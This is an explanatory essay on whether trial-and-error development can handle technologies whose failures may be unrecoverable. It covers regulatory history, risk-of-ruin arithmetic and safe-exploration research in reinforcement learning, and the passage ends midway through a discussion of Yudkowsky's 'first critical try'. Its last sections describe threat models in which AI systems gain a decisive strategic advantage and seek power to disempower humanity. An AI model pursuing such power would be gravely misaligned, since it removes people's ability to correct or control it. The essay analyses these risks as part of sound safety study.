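# Bounding the Cost of Early Failures in the Iterative Development of Advanced AI

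## How trial and error works and what it requires of failures

Iterative development means building a version of something, seeing how it fails, correcting it and building the next. Engineers made bridges and aircraft safe largely in this way. AI companies also work this way. They release a model, testers and users find its faults, and the company tries to remove them from the next one. The method requires each failure to be bounded, meaning that even at its worst it does little enough damage for people to carry on and correct what went wrong. People seldom state this assumption because it usually holds.

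Some researchers think a sufficiently powerful AI system could fail in a way that leaves the people affected unable to recover what they lost or try again. Others expect AI to become safe as other technologies did, through a long series of failures that each do limited damage. They disagree partly about AI and partly about trial and error, and the argument about trial and error is much older.

### The loop and its four conditions

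In the 1870s American farmers began to spray their orchards with inorganic pesticides, and beekeepers soon noticed that they were losing bees. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates dangerous civilian technologies, describes the response. Orchardists doubted the beekeepers at first, but they listened because they needed bees to pollinate their crops. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming, and the orchardists quickly followed the advice.

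This episode included every step of the loop. Farmers tried something, it failed, beekeepers noticed, entomologists worked out the cause, advisers proposed a correction, and farmers tried again the next spring. Nobody had to understand bee physiology in advance. The episode took up to two decades, and some bees and presumably some fruit were lost.

A failure can improve the next attempt only if four things are true:

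- someone survives it with the means to continue;
- someone who can act on it notices it;
- they notice it in time;
- they can correct its cause.

The bee deaths met all four conditions, which is why the story is uneventful. Other cases in the same book show what happens when one condition is missing.

Trial and error needs people to survive a failure and learn from it. In 1984 a pesticide chemical leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killing at least two thousand people and injuring nearly two hundred thousand. Chemical companies around the world then reviewed their safety procedures, so in one sense trial and error worked. It has often worked this way, with people in one place learning from a failure that harmed people in another, but this is possible only if the failure leaves some places unharmed. A failure can also take away the means to continue without killing anyone.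 The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania gave nearby residents an average radiation dose of less than 1 percent of what they receive each year from natural background sources, but it was a financial disaster for the utility that owned the plant.

Three Mile Island also shows that a failure can be reported and still go unnoticed. Several years earlier, a similar problem at another reactor, Davis-Besse, was reported to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactors. The NRC was receiving thousands of reports of minor mishaps and flaws every year, and this one apparently got lost among them. News of a failure has to reach someone with the power to change something, and the time from the failure until it does is the detection lag.

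Trial and error can fail even when a harm is eventually discovered, if the discovery takes too long. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. In 1891 a magazine warned about the hundreds of tons of poison that arsenic sprays were adding to American fields, but the effect farmers could see was a larger usable harvest. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards held up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive. Harm of this kind grows with both the length of the lag and the spread of the product during it. If use doubles every year, a five-year lag means that thirty-two times as many people are using the product when the harm is discovered as when it began.

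That leaves correction, which can fail in two ways. First, people may not be able to tell what caused the failure. If a police department sends more patrols into a district and crime falls, the cause may be the patrols, the economy or the weather, and a department that draws the wrong lesson will be surprised when the same tactic does nothing elsewhere. Second, people may know the cause but lack the power to remove it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing fluorocarbons, which scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer, but few other countries followed, and by the mid-1980s the world was releasing as much ozone-depleting material as at the height of the controversy. Governments agreed on joint limits in 1987, in the Montreal Protocol. The British scholar David Collingridge called the general pattern the dilemma of control. While a technology is young and easy to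 change, people cannot yet see its harms, and by the time they see them, it has become hard to change.

### Why not work it out in advance?

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, made the best-known argument against relying on thinking harder beforehand to get things right the first time. That is the obvious alternative to trial and error when failures can do this much harm.

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, argued that most decision makers handle complex problems by making "successive limited comparisons" among a few options, an approach that became known as incrementalism. In his example, an official making policy on inflation decides to keep prices level, considers one or two other goals such as employment, and ignores most of the rest. The textbook method would require the official to list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection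 of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of every other. He would then compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to removing all public controls, to find the one that yields the most value. Lindblom held that this method is feasible only for very simple problems. A policy made by limited comparisons will usually be wrong somewhere, so the official has to watch its effects and adjust it.

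Two years later, Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, argued that the textbook method fails because people have limited information and a limited ability to grasp, calculate and remember. His example was the federal budget, which ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings behind it. No person or committee could understand it well enough to make all the comparisons a full review would need.

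Lindblom agreed that dividing the work helps but denied that it removes the limit. Someone at the top still has to coordinate the parts and handle whatever does not divide neatly. Subordinates pass up distorted facts, sometimes on purpose, and each subcommittee develops its own goals. No amount of calculation would resolve people's disagreements about what they are trying to achieve, either. A legislator who wants a tax cut for its own sake and one who wants it as a means to full employment can agree on the cut, though they might never agree on how to rank their goals. Lindblom even thought it quite possible that striving for a more comprehensive view would make decisions worse.

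Lindblom based this claim on familiar facts about Congress and everyday life, and he said he would like to see research document it. Computers have since greatly eased the limits on calculation and memory. They have done less to settle disagreement over ends, and a designer cannot look up how a new machine will behave in untested conditions. It still seems safe to make the more modest claim that analysis of a complex problem will leave errors that somebody will have to find and fix.

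But the argument shows only that people *must* rely on correcting errors, not that they can recover from those errors. A government that misjudges this year's budget can pass a better one next year. Morone and Woodhouse observe that the literature built on ideas like Lindblom's implies that most problems are like this, with bearable errors and fairly prompt feedback. Their book is about what to do when errors are unavoidable and one of them might be a catastrophe.

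### Five strategies for dangerous technologies

Morone and Woodhouse set out to explain why Americans had spent decades surrounding themselves with hazardous technologies without suffering the disaster critics had predicted. They studied the regulation of toxic chemicals, nuclear power and recombinant DNA research (splicing genes from one organism into another), along with the threats to the ozone layer and the climate.

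They give four reasons why problems like these are hard to solve by trial and error. A trial may cover a huge area, even the whole planet, and expose billions of people to a single mistake. The effects may be partly or wholly irreversible, since a contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover and extinction is permanent. Feedback may come very late. And there may be too many hazards to watch, as with the more than sixty thousand chemicals then in commercial use. Each reason undermines one or more of the four conditions. For instance, a planet-wide trial leaves nobody outside it to learn from the failure, and having too many hazards to watch leads to the Davis-Besse problem, in which nobody reads the warning that exists.

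Regulators had nonetheless found ways to cope, which Morone and Woodhouse sort into five strategies. None of their cases used all five fully.

The most important strategy is to protect against the worst outcome before knowing whether it is likely. An error becomes a catastrophe through a chain of events, and regulators can break the chain at several points. They can ban the technology outright, ban its most dangerous uses, or cap the amount in use. They can allow it but add safeguards that stop an error from turning into an accident. They can put barriers around it, as regulators did with early reactors and gene-splicing experiments. Or they can prepare to treat the injured. A ban is usually impractical and treatment is usually incomplete, so regulators rely mostly on the measures in between.

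The book's second strategy is to err on the side of caution when deciding how strong the protection should be. This includes making the promoter of a technology show that it is safe instead of making the public show that it is dangerous. But caution has no natural stopping point. The Delaney Clause, for example, banned adding any amount of a carcinogen to food. As instruments improved, chemists could find traces of something suspect in virtually every food, so regulators rarely applied the rule. Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, went further and argued that societies become safer by taking risks and recovering from them.

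Testing comes next, because a deliberate experiment can reveal a harm before the public suffers it. Some hazards are much easier to test than others. Nobody can run a trial of the global atmosphere. Engineers could in principle melt down a reactor in a desert, but a meltdown can take many courses and one test would show only one of them. Chemicals are easier to test, but laboratories had adequately tested only about two thousand to see whether they cause cancer, so regulators also have to set priorities. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked first at chemicals that companies made in large volumes, that resembled known carcinogens, or that reached many people.

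The last strategy is to learn from experience through trial and error, with the other four strategies providing protection. Morone and Woodhouse considered it the least developed of the five. Regulators mostly waited for errors to appear when they could have prepared to catch them. Many people in the nuclear industry also had an incentive not to propose safer designs for new reactors, because they believed regulators would then make them rebuild the old ones. And because builders had partly custom-designed each reactor for its site, a lesson from one often did not apply to the next.

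### Why the strategies do not replace trial and error

Morone and Woodhouse deny that following this list would prevent all errors. Their best evidence is the NRC's 1982 attempt to define how safe a reactor must be. The NRC proposed that a person living near a reactor should face a risk of dying in a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in any accident. About five in ten thousand Americans died in accidents each year, so the permitted risk was five in ten million a year. With two hundred people living within a mile of the plant, that is one death per ten thousand years of operation (200 × 5 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1/10,000).

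Even if a country had a hundred such reactors, all exactly at the limit, they should together cause only one such death in a century. Morone and Woodhouse point out that confirming that the reactors meet the goal would take hundreds of years of operation. People can learn from experience that a technology is much more dangerous than its builders claimed, but they cannot confirm in any useful time that a very rare disaster is as rare as it should be.

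The alternative is to calculate the risk. In a fault tree analysis, engineers list every sequence of breakdowns that could lead to a serious accident, estimate the probability of each breakdown from ordinary industrial experience, combine these into a probability for each sequence, and add up the sequences. The total can be wrong because engineers may miss a sequence, treat two safety systems as independent when a single fault could disable both, or underestimate how often operators make mistakes. Morone and Woodhouse thought such studies were valuable for finding the weak points in a design but unreliable for judging whether it is safe. This matches Lindblom's conclusion, but for a problem where errors do serious harm.

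They therefore advise changing the problem until trial and error can handle it. If an error could be catastrophic, they recommend limiting the damage it can do before proceeding. If causes are tangled, they recommend a pilot program under controlled conditions. If feedback is slow, they recommend trying several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium enrichment because there was no time to try each method in turn. This last remedy looks weaker than the others. It suits a search for a method that works, but when the slow feedback is about hidden harm, running several trials at once exposes more people during the same wait.

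Morone and Woodhouse concede that the record behind this advice is free of catastrophe partly because of luck and perhaps partly because some consequences had not yet arrived. They remark that the ecosystem had been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected. All five of their cases come from a country that had escaped disaster, so it is hard to tell whether regulation worked well or the hazards were milder than people feared. They also report that no nation had done anything about the greenhouse effect beyond research. The book makes a good case that sensible people can build the conditions for trial and error around a dangerous technology, but it does not show that they can do so for every technology.

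### Undoing a failure, limiting its reach, exposing less to it

Protection against a costly failure can take quite different forms, and three of them are easy to run together.

One way to limit the harm from a failure is to make the failure reversible. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much the undoing costs, how long it takes and how complete it is. It also depends on what is being undone, because a decision can be easier to reverse than its effects. In 1974 the EPA approved a pesticide called leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes. After workers at a Texas plant that made it developed severe nervous disorders, and the press reported it, the agency quickly withdrew its approval. That was easy to do, but it could not cure the workers.

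Containment limits what a failing system can reach. Unlike an undo button, a barrier can limit damage during a failure, before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. But people have to put the barrier in the right place and make it strong enough for a failure they have not yet seen.

In staged deployment, developers limit how much is exposed to a possible failure at first. For example, a farmer sprays a new pesticide on one orchard, and the rest of the county adopts it only if the first results are good. This keeps the first failure small even if the product is no safer, nothing contains it, and its effects can't be reversed. But it works only if the danger appears at the small scale and before the next stage. A pesticide that causes cancer after twenty years would pass every stage of a five-year introduction, and the whole county would be using it by the time of the first diagnosis.

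## Repeated trials when one failure can end the process

If a county learns too late that its pesticide causes cancer, people suffer badly, but farmers can still stop spraying and try something else. Some failures leave nobody able to try again. People often say that a technology capable of such failures has an "unbounded downside", but they use the phrase for three different problems, only one of which makes trial and error completely unworkable.

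### Three meanings of unbounded downside

Sometimes the phrase means only that nobody knows the upper limit on the damage. An insurer that covers a warehouse can lose at most the value of the building and its contents, but an insurer that covers a new pesticide doesn't know the most it could lose. The worst case may turn out to be modest, and people can often reduce the uncertainty by testing the pesticide or capping how much of it farmers use.

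Other people mean that enormous losses, though rare, are common enough to dominate the expected loss. Suppose the chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is 1/x, for every x above 1. Accidents costing between $1 million and $10 million then contribute about $2.3 million to the expected loss. Accidents costing between $10 million and $100 million are ten times as costly but ten times as rare, so they contribute the same amount, as does every tenfold range after that. These ranges never end, so the expected loss is infinite even though every accident has a finite cost. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. In milder cases the expected loss is finite but a few huge accidents make up most of it, so an observer can learn little about its size from years of ordinary accidents.

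Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance can create a fat tail. Suppose the possible strengths of the climate's response to carbon dioxide follow a bell curve, which has a thin tail, but researchers do not know how wide the curve is. They have to average over all the widths that their data allow, and the wide curves fatten the tail of the average. More data weaken this effect but do not remove it. Weitzman combined this effect with a common assumption in economics, that people's loss of well-being grows without limit as their consumption falls towards zero. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected loss can then be infinite, or can depend almost entirely on the limit an analyst sets on the worst case, even if catastrophe is very unlikely.

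One objection is that the infinity comes from the assumption about well-being as much as from the climate. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should give up nearly everything they own to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, which nobody does. Once an analyst puts a finite value on the worst outcome, the expected loss becomes finite too. After the economist William Nordhaus and others had responded to the theorem, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formalism. That seems reasonable, because the expected loss still depends heavily on which finite value the analyst picks.

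The third problem is what probability theory calls an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. Take a gambler who walks into a casino with $100 and no credit. He knows he can lose at most $100, so his loss has no fat tail. But once he has lost the money he cannot place another bet, however much he has learned about the game. A fat-tailed loss may be far larger and still leave people who can repair the damage and redesign whatever caused it. After an absorbing state is reached, no one can try again, even if they noticed the failure and understood its cause. A small immediate loss can therefore do great harm, because it also removes every later attempt and whatever those attempts would have achieved.

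Whether a state is absorbing depends on whose process it ends. Bankruptcy stops a chemical company's experiments, but its competitors can learn from them. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by whether they are personal, local or global, and by whether they are endurable or terminal, meaning that they would destroy or permanently cripple their victims. A world war with conventional weapons is globally endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, though it is terminal for many individuals and perhaps for whole peoples. Bostrom called a risk "existential" if it is both global and terminal, that is, if it would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He concluded that people cannot handle such risks by trial and error: "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." They have to foresee the threat and act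 before it arrives, even if that is expensive.

By definition, no one can learn from an error that ends everything, but experience before that point can still be useful. Bostrom remarks that impacts by smaller asteroids help people estimate the chance of a larger one, although he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. People can also run a risk of ruin and survive. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew then.

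So a process with an absorbing state may still run for a long time, and people may learn a great deal from it. Whether AI development contains such a state is a separate question. The way risk builds up over repeated trials can be calculated arithmetically.

### How the risk of ruin adds up

Suppose the first trial has probability p₁ of ending the process. The process survives it with probability 1 − p₁. If the trials are independent, a fraction 1 − p₂ of the cases that survive the first trial also survive the second, so the chance of surviving both is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Continuing in this way, the chance of surviving n trials is

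(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Everything then depends on how the risk changes from one trial to the next. Here is the chance of survival under three patterns.

| Risk of ruin at each trial | After 10 trials | After 100 trials | After 1,000 trials | With no limit on trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 5% at first, then halving each time | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
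| 5% divided by the number of the trial | 86.2% | 77.0% | 68.6% | 0 |

Over ten trials, a constant 1 percent risk of ruin per trial is about as dangerous as a risk that starts at 5 percent and halves each time. Over a hundred trials, the constant risk is far worse, with a total chance of ruin of about 63 percent. If the risk keeps halving, the total never exceeds about 9.7 percent, however long the process runs.

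In the last row the risk also falls towards zero, to 2.5 percent at the second trial, 1.7 percent at the third and 0.05 percent at the hundredth. Ruin is nonetheless certain eventually. The reason lies in the sum of the risks. Because 1 − p is never larger than e to the power −p, the chance of survival is never larger than e to the power of minus that sum. If the sum grows without limit, survival goes to zero. And the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does grow without limit, since the third and fourth terms together exceed one half, so do the next four terms, so do the next eight, and so on. When the risk halves each time, the sum is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 percent, and the chance of ruin can't be more than the sum of the risks. (It is slightly less, 9.7 percent, because a later trial can only cause ruin if the earlier ones did not.)

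Learning from each trial therefore makes a long process safe only if it reduces the risk fast enough to keep the sum of the risks across trials small.

Reading only the last column can mislead. Dividing 5 percent by the number of the trial makes ruin certain in the limit, but the process still has a 49 percent chance of surviving a million trials. A developer who plans twenty trials should care about the total risk over those twenty, where the early trials matter most. When the risk halves each time, half of the 10 percent total comes from the first trial, before anyone has learned anything from the series. Reducing that part requires knowledge from other sources, such as theory, experience with similar technologies, or tests in which failure does no lasting harm.

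The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the product formula holds without independence if each pᵢ is the risk at trial i given that all earlier trials went well. But then one cannot simply use the same value for every pᵢ.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 2 percent risk of ruin at every trial. The average risk of the first trial is 1 percent. The chance of surviving a hundred trials is 57 percent, compared with 37 percent if every trial carried an independent 1 percent risk, because there is an even chance that the technology is harmless. Each success is also some evidence that it is harmless, so after a hundred successes the estimated risk of the next trial falls to about 0.2 percent. The technology itself has not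 become safer, and if it is dangerous, the next trial still carries a 2 percent risk.

A hundred machines of the same design may share one hidden fault, in which case they all fail or none does. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is then closer to 1 percent than to the 63 percent expected if failures were independent. Dependence between trials can also increase the risk. An accident may use up the reserves that would have absorbed the next one, or success may make developers confident enough to move on to something more powerful and riskier.

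### Why the best average can mean ruin

When trials repeat and one failure can end the process, choosing whatever has the highest expected value can lead to near-certain ruin. This weakens a developer's possible reply that any worthwhile activity carries some risk and that the sensible course is to maximize expected value.

Suppose a gambler can bet at even money on a coin that she knows lands her way 60 percent of the time. If she stakes everything she has, she doubles it with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it, so her expected wealth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what she started with. Any smaller stake gives a lower expected wealth, and this is true in every round, so a gambler who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything each time. After ten rounds her expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times her starting sum, but her chance of having any money at all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

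Both numbers are correct. If a thousand gamblers did this, about six would end up with 1,024 times their money and the rest would have nothing, so the average would be roughly six times what they started with. That average would be a good guide if the gamblers had agreed to share their winnings. It is a poor guide for a gambler on her own, who gets only her own result, and for a society, which has only one future.

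The usual alternative is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It tells the gambler to maximize the expected logarithm of her wealth, which amounts to maximizing its long-run rate of growth. If she stakes a fraction f each time, she chooses f to maximize

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

The slope of this expression is zero when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2, so she stakes 20 percent of her current wealth each round. Her expected wealth after ten rounds is 1.48 times her starting sum, compared with 6.2 times for the gambler who stakes everything. But in the most likely outcome, six wins and four losses, she has 22 percent more than she began with, while the other gambler has nothing.

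The logarithm prevents ruin because it falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. Critics found a similar assumption implausible in Weitzman's theorem, and it has the same awkward consequence here. A strict follower of the rule would refuse any chance of losing everything, however small the chance or large the reward, whereas people accept a tiny risk of death when they cross the road to buy a newspaper. Kelly's rule also assumes that the gambler knows the odds and can choose how much to stake. A developer may not know the chance of a disaster, or how to put at risk only a fifth of what the disaster could destroy. The example shows that an average can look excellent while nearly every actual sequence of trials ends in disaster. It does not show that people should accept no risk of ruin.

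### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

The gambler knew her odds from the start, but in most real cases people try things to find out the odds, and they may ruin themselves in the process. Researchers have studied this problem formally in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe the learner, or agent, as moving through a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Most proofs that an agent will learn a good policy assume that the process is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012)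 put the assumption informally: "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." The assumption fails for a robot helicopter learning to fly, because a crash can leave it unable to fly again.

Without the assumption, no learning method can guarantee a good result for an agent that has no other information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and that choice is irreversible. To choose well reliably, it needs either prior knowledge or someone to ask.

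Moldovan and Abbeel give their agent prior beliefs about how its surroundings might work and let it explore only in ways that leave it able to return. More exactly, they call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it can get back to its starting point with probability at least δ when its operator recalls it at a random moment. The agent must also know the way back. In one of their examples, it is certain that a return route exists but doesn't know which of two places the route runs through, so going out is unsafe.

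They proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter test that is easier to compute. The agent never falls below its safety level if its beliefs are accurate, but it sometimes rejects a move that would have been safe.

To test this, they simulated a rover exploring a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb back up them, so a crater could trap it permanently. With an ordinary exploration algorithm, it soon got stuck in one. The safe algorithm learned more than twice as much about the terrain as the ordinary one with δ set at 0.98, and about eleven times as much at 0.70. Some caution helped the rover learn because it avoided getting trapped early, but too much reduced how much it learned. Complete safety, with δ at 1.0, was not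 possible.

Even a 98 percent chance of return may not be safe enough for repeated trips. By the product formula, a rover that makes 35 separate trips at that probability has about a 49 percent chance of returning from all of them. The guarantee also depends on the agent's initial beliefs, which in this case came from satellite measurements of Mars. A later paper, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), obtained similar guarantees with less computation, but its agent has to start from a set of points already known to be safe. Returning is also a narrow definition of safety, since a robot could return undamaged after doing permanent harm to someone else.

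Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that an agent is bound to be destroyed or incapacitated if it starts with no such knowledge and explores enough to be sure of finding the best policy. They studied asymptotically optimal agents, meaning agents that, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, eventually do as well as anything could *from their current position*. This is a weak requirement, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it if it does as well as possible inside the trap.

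The theorem by Cohen and colleagues needs one assumption about the real world, that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever. They call this assumption "No Heaven". An agent that had found such a course of action could stop exploring. Under this assumption, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, and they regard such restriction as incapacitation.

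To see why, suppose the agent has pulled a lever a thousand times and gained nothing. Its experience is still consistent with a world in which the next pull brings maximum reward forever. An agent that must do well in every possible world cannot dismiss that one, so it has to pull again. The same reasoning applies after every pull and to every other action, so the agent never stops trying any of them. If each attempt at some dangerous action has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent (the constant risk in the first row of the table), its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

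The theorem concerns unlimited time and a guarantee that covers every conceivable world, which is more than any engineer asks for. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he was right not to test it. A standard Bayesian agent may also decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the danger. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, although the agent gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best policy for a chance of surviving.

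Mentee is a less ambitious agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Mentee provably performs at least as well as the mentor eventually, and its chance of handing over control provably falls to zero. In a simulated ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps, it handed over about 7 percent of its moves. It earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random.

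Mentee is only as safe as its mentor when it explores, and it has no safety guarantee otherwise. When it acts alone on what it has learned, it may generalize badly and destroy itself. To address this, Plaut, Zhu and Russell made avoiding catastrophe the agent's goal. In their model, the payoff of each decision is the chance that it does not cause a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of surviving all the decisions. They measure the agent's regret, the amount by which its chance of survival falls short of the mentor's.

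When one failure can end the process, it is not enough for the average regret per decision to fall to zero, which is the usual standard in learning theory. A system that makes 100 decisions with a 1 percent risk each has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it makes 10,000 decisions with a 0.1 percent risk each, the average risk is ten times lower, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 0.01 percent. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to fall to zero as the number of decisions grows.

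Their first result is that, in general, an agent that consults its mentor on a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. There are far more regions than questions the agent asks, so it has to keep guessing.

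They then show that the agent can succeed under two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a class simple enough for an agent to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic. Second, an action that the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one, which they call local generalization. For example, a doctor who has learned how to treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can usually treat a 3.1 mm spot the same way. The agent gradually learns the mentor's policy and asks for help whenever its situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. It makes few mistakes, and they are unlikely to be disastrous because they happen only in familiar situations. As the number of decisions grows, its total regret and the share of decisions on which it needs help both approach zero.

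An agent could satisfy this by staying safe without doing anything useful. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under similar assumptions, an agent can also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while needing help less and less often. Their result holds in a world with irreversible mistakes, no resets and infinitely many possible situations. Earlier proofs that used a mentor covered only a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

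These results show that an agent can learn safely where some mistakes are permanent, but it may need many questions and decisions to do so. In the 2025 paper, the limit on questions grows with the number of decisions T as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million decisions, the limit is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constants, so the agent might have to ask about half the time. The limit on extra catastrophic risk shrinks so slowly that, with the same ten dimensions, halving it would take about four million times as many decisions. These are worst-case limits and an agent may do much better in practice, but they are far from a practical guarantee for a system operating in anything as varied as the real world.

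The agent must also be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, an agent that treats the two spots on the X-ray as similar will not ask for help when it should.

The most important requirement is a safe mentor. The theorems guarantee that the agent will be almost as safe as its mentor, which is little protection if the mentor's own policy leads to catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues (2024) write that high-stakes applications of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no such mentor.

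## Whether advanced AI development includes an attempt that cannot be repeated

When a chatbot misbehaves, the company that made it can withdraw it and train another. AI development contains an absorbing state only if some future system could take that option away from everyone. Several researchers think one could, and their argument has three premises:

- at some point an AI system, or a set of them, will be able to disempower humanity if it tries;
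- from then on, people are safe only as long as the AI does not try;
- if it does try, people will be unable to recover what they lost or start again.

Researchers say AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage" when they are in a position to disempower humanity. The first time people rely on AIs in that position, the AIs have to behave well. Researchers call this first reliance the "first critical try", where the "try" is the developers' attempt to build something safe.

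An AI "tries" to take power, in this sense, if it selects actions that lead to it gaining power, which doesn't require it to be conscious or hostile. It might select such actions because control over money and computers helps with almost any other goal.

To conclude that the first critical try will fail, we must also assume that people will not have learned enough by then from systems too weak to do such damage. Most of the disagreement among researchers is about this assumption.

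### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Alignment is the problem of building AI that pursues the goals people would want it to. He argues that developers must solve it on the first critical try at running a dangerously intelligent system, because an unaligned one would kill everybody. His examples of such a system include one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that can design microscopic machines and pay someone who doesn't know their purpose to put the ingredients together.

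Yudkowsky says most of the danger comes from the lack of retries. He thinks alignment is possible, and expects that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world, they would work out within a century which ideas succeed. He also sets a low bar for success and would accept a powerful AI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky argues that developers can't avoid the danger by stopping before they reach dangerous systems, because somebody else would carry on. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. In his view, an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop them. The claim that others would carry on is a prediction about politics, and governments could prove it wrong by agreeing on limits and enforcing them.

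### Why survivable skirmishes do not make a war repeatable

AI development involves thousands of small failures, and nearly all of them kill nobody. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (4 May 2026), Yudkowsky argues against inferring from this that developers get many tries. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. His main example is the French defence against Germany in the Second World War.

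In 1929 France began to build the Maginot Line, a very expensive network of border forts. The forts had underground railways to protect their supplies and would have easily held in the First World War. French planners left some gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest. They calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give French troops time to block the way. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes before the French could respond, and France fell.

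An army can lose a hundred skirmishes and learn from each, but it fights the war only once, because losing the war takes away the means to fight it again. Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that France has only one chance, because French and German soldiers will clash many times and France will not fall when one French soldier does. Both reasons are true, but Yudkowsky calls the official's conclusion a fallacy of composition. Similarly, a company can redesign a shoe as often as it wants, but it usually gets one chance to succeed as a business before the money runs out.

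He uses the same war to answer two other replies. The first is that AI will improve gradually, which would give everyone time to adjust. He answers that the German battalions also crossed the border one after another, and France could not rebuild its defences between the first and the last. The second is that developers will have plenty of experience by the time it matters. He answers that France had plenty from the previous war, and some of it made its generals confident in mistaken beliefs.

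The comparison has limits. Germany's attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded, so having only one does not show how likely success is. France also got another chance, because countries that had not fallen drove the Germans out in 1944. The case of AI looks worse in this respect, because humanity would have no outside allies to rescue it.

Yudkowsky says that people can learn from earlier systems, and claims only that they will not learn enough. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that they could gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. In 2026 he added that experience with earlier space probes had helped NASA's Mars Observer get almost all the way to Mars before it failed.

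### How likely failure is

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people make critical tries all the time. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and can't learn from the mistake if it does. Someone who opens three bottles a day for eighty years makes about 88,000 of these tries. If each carried a one-in-a-billion risk, the total risk would be less than one in ten thousand.

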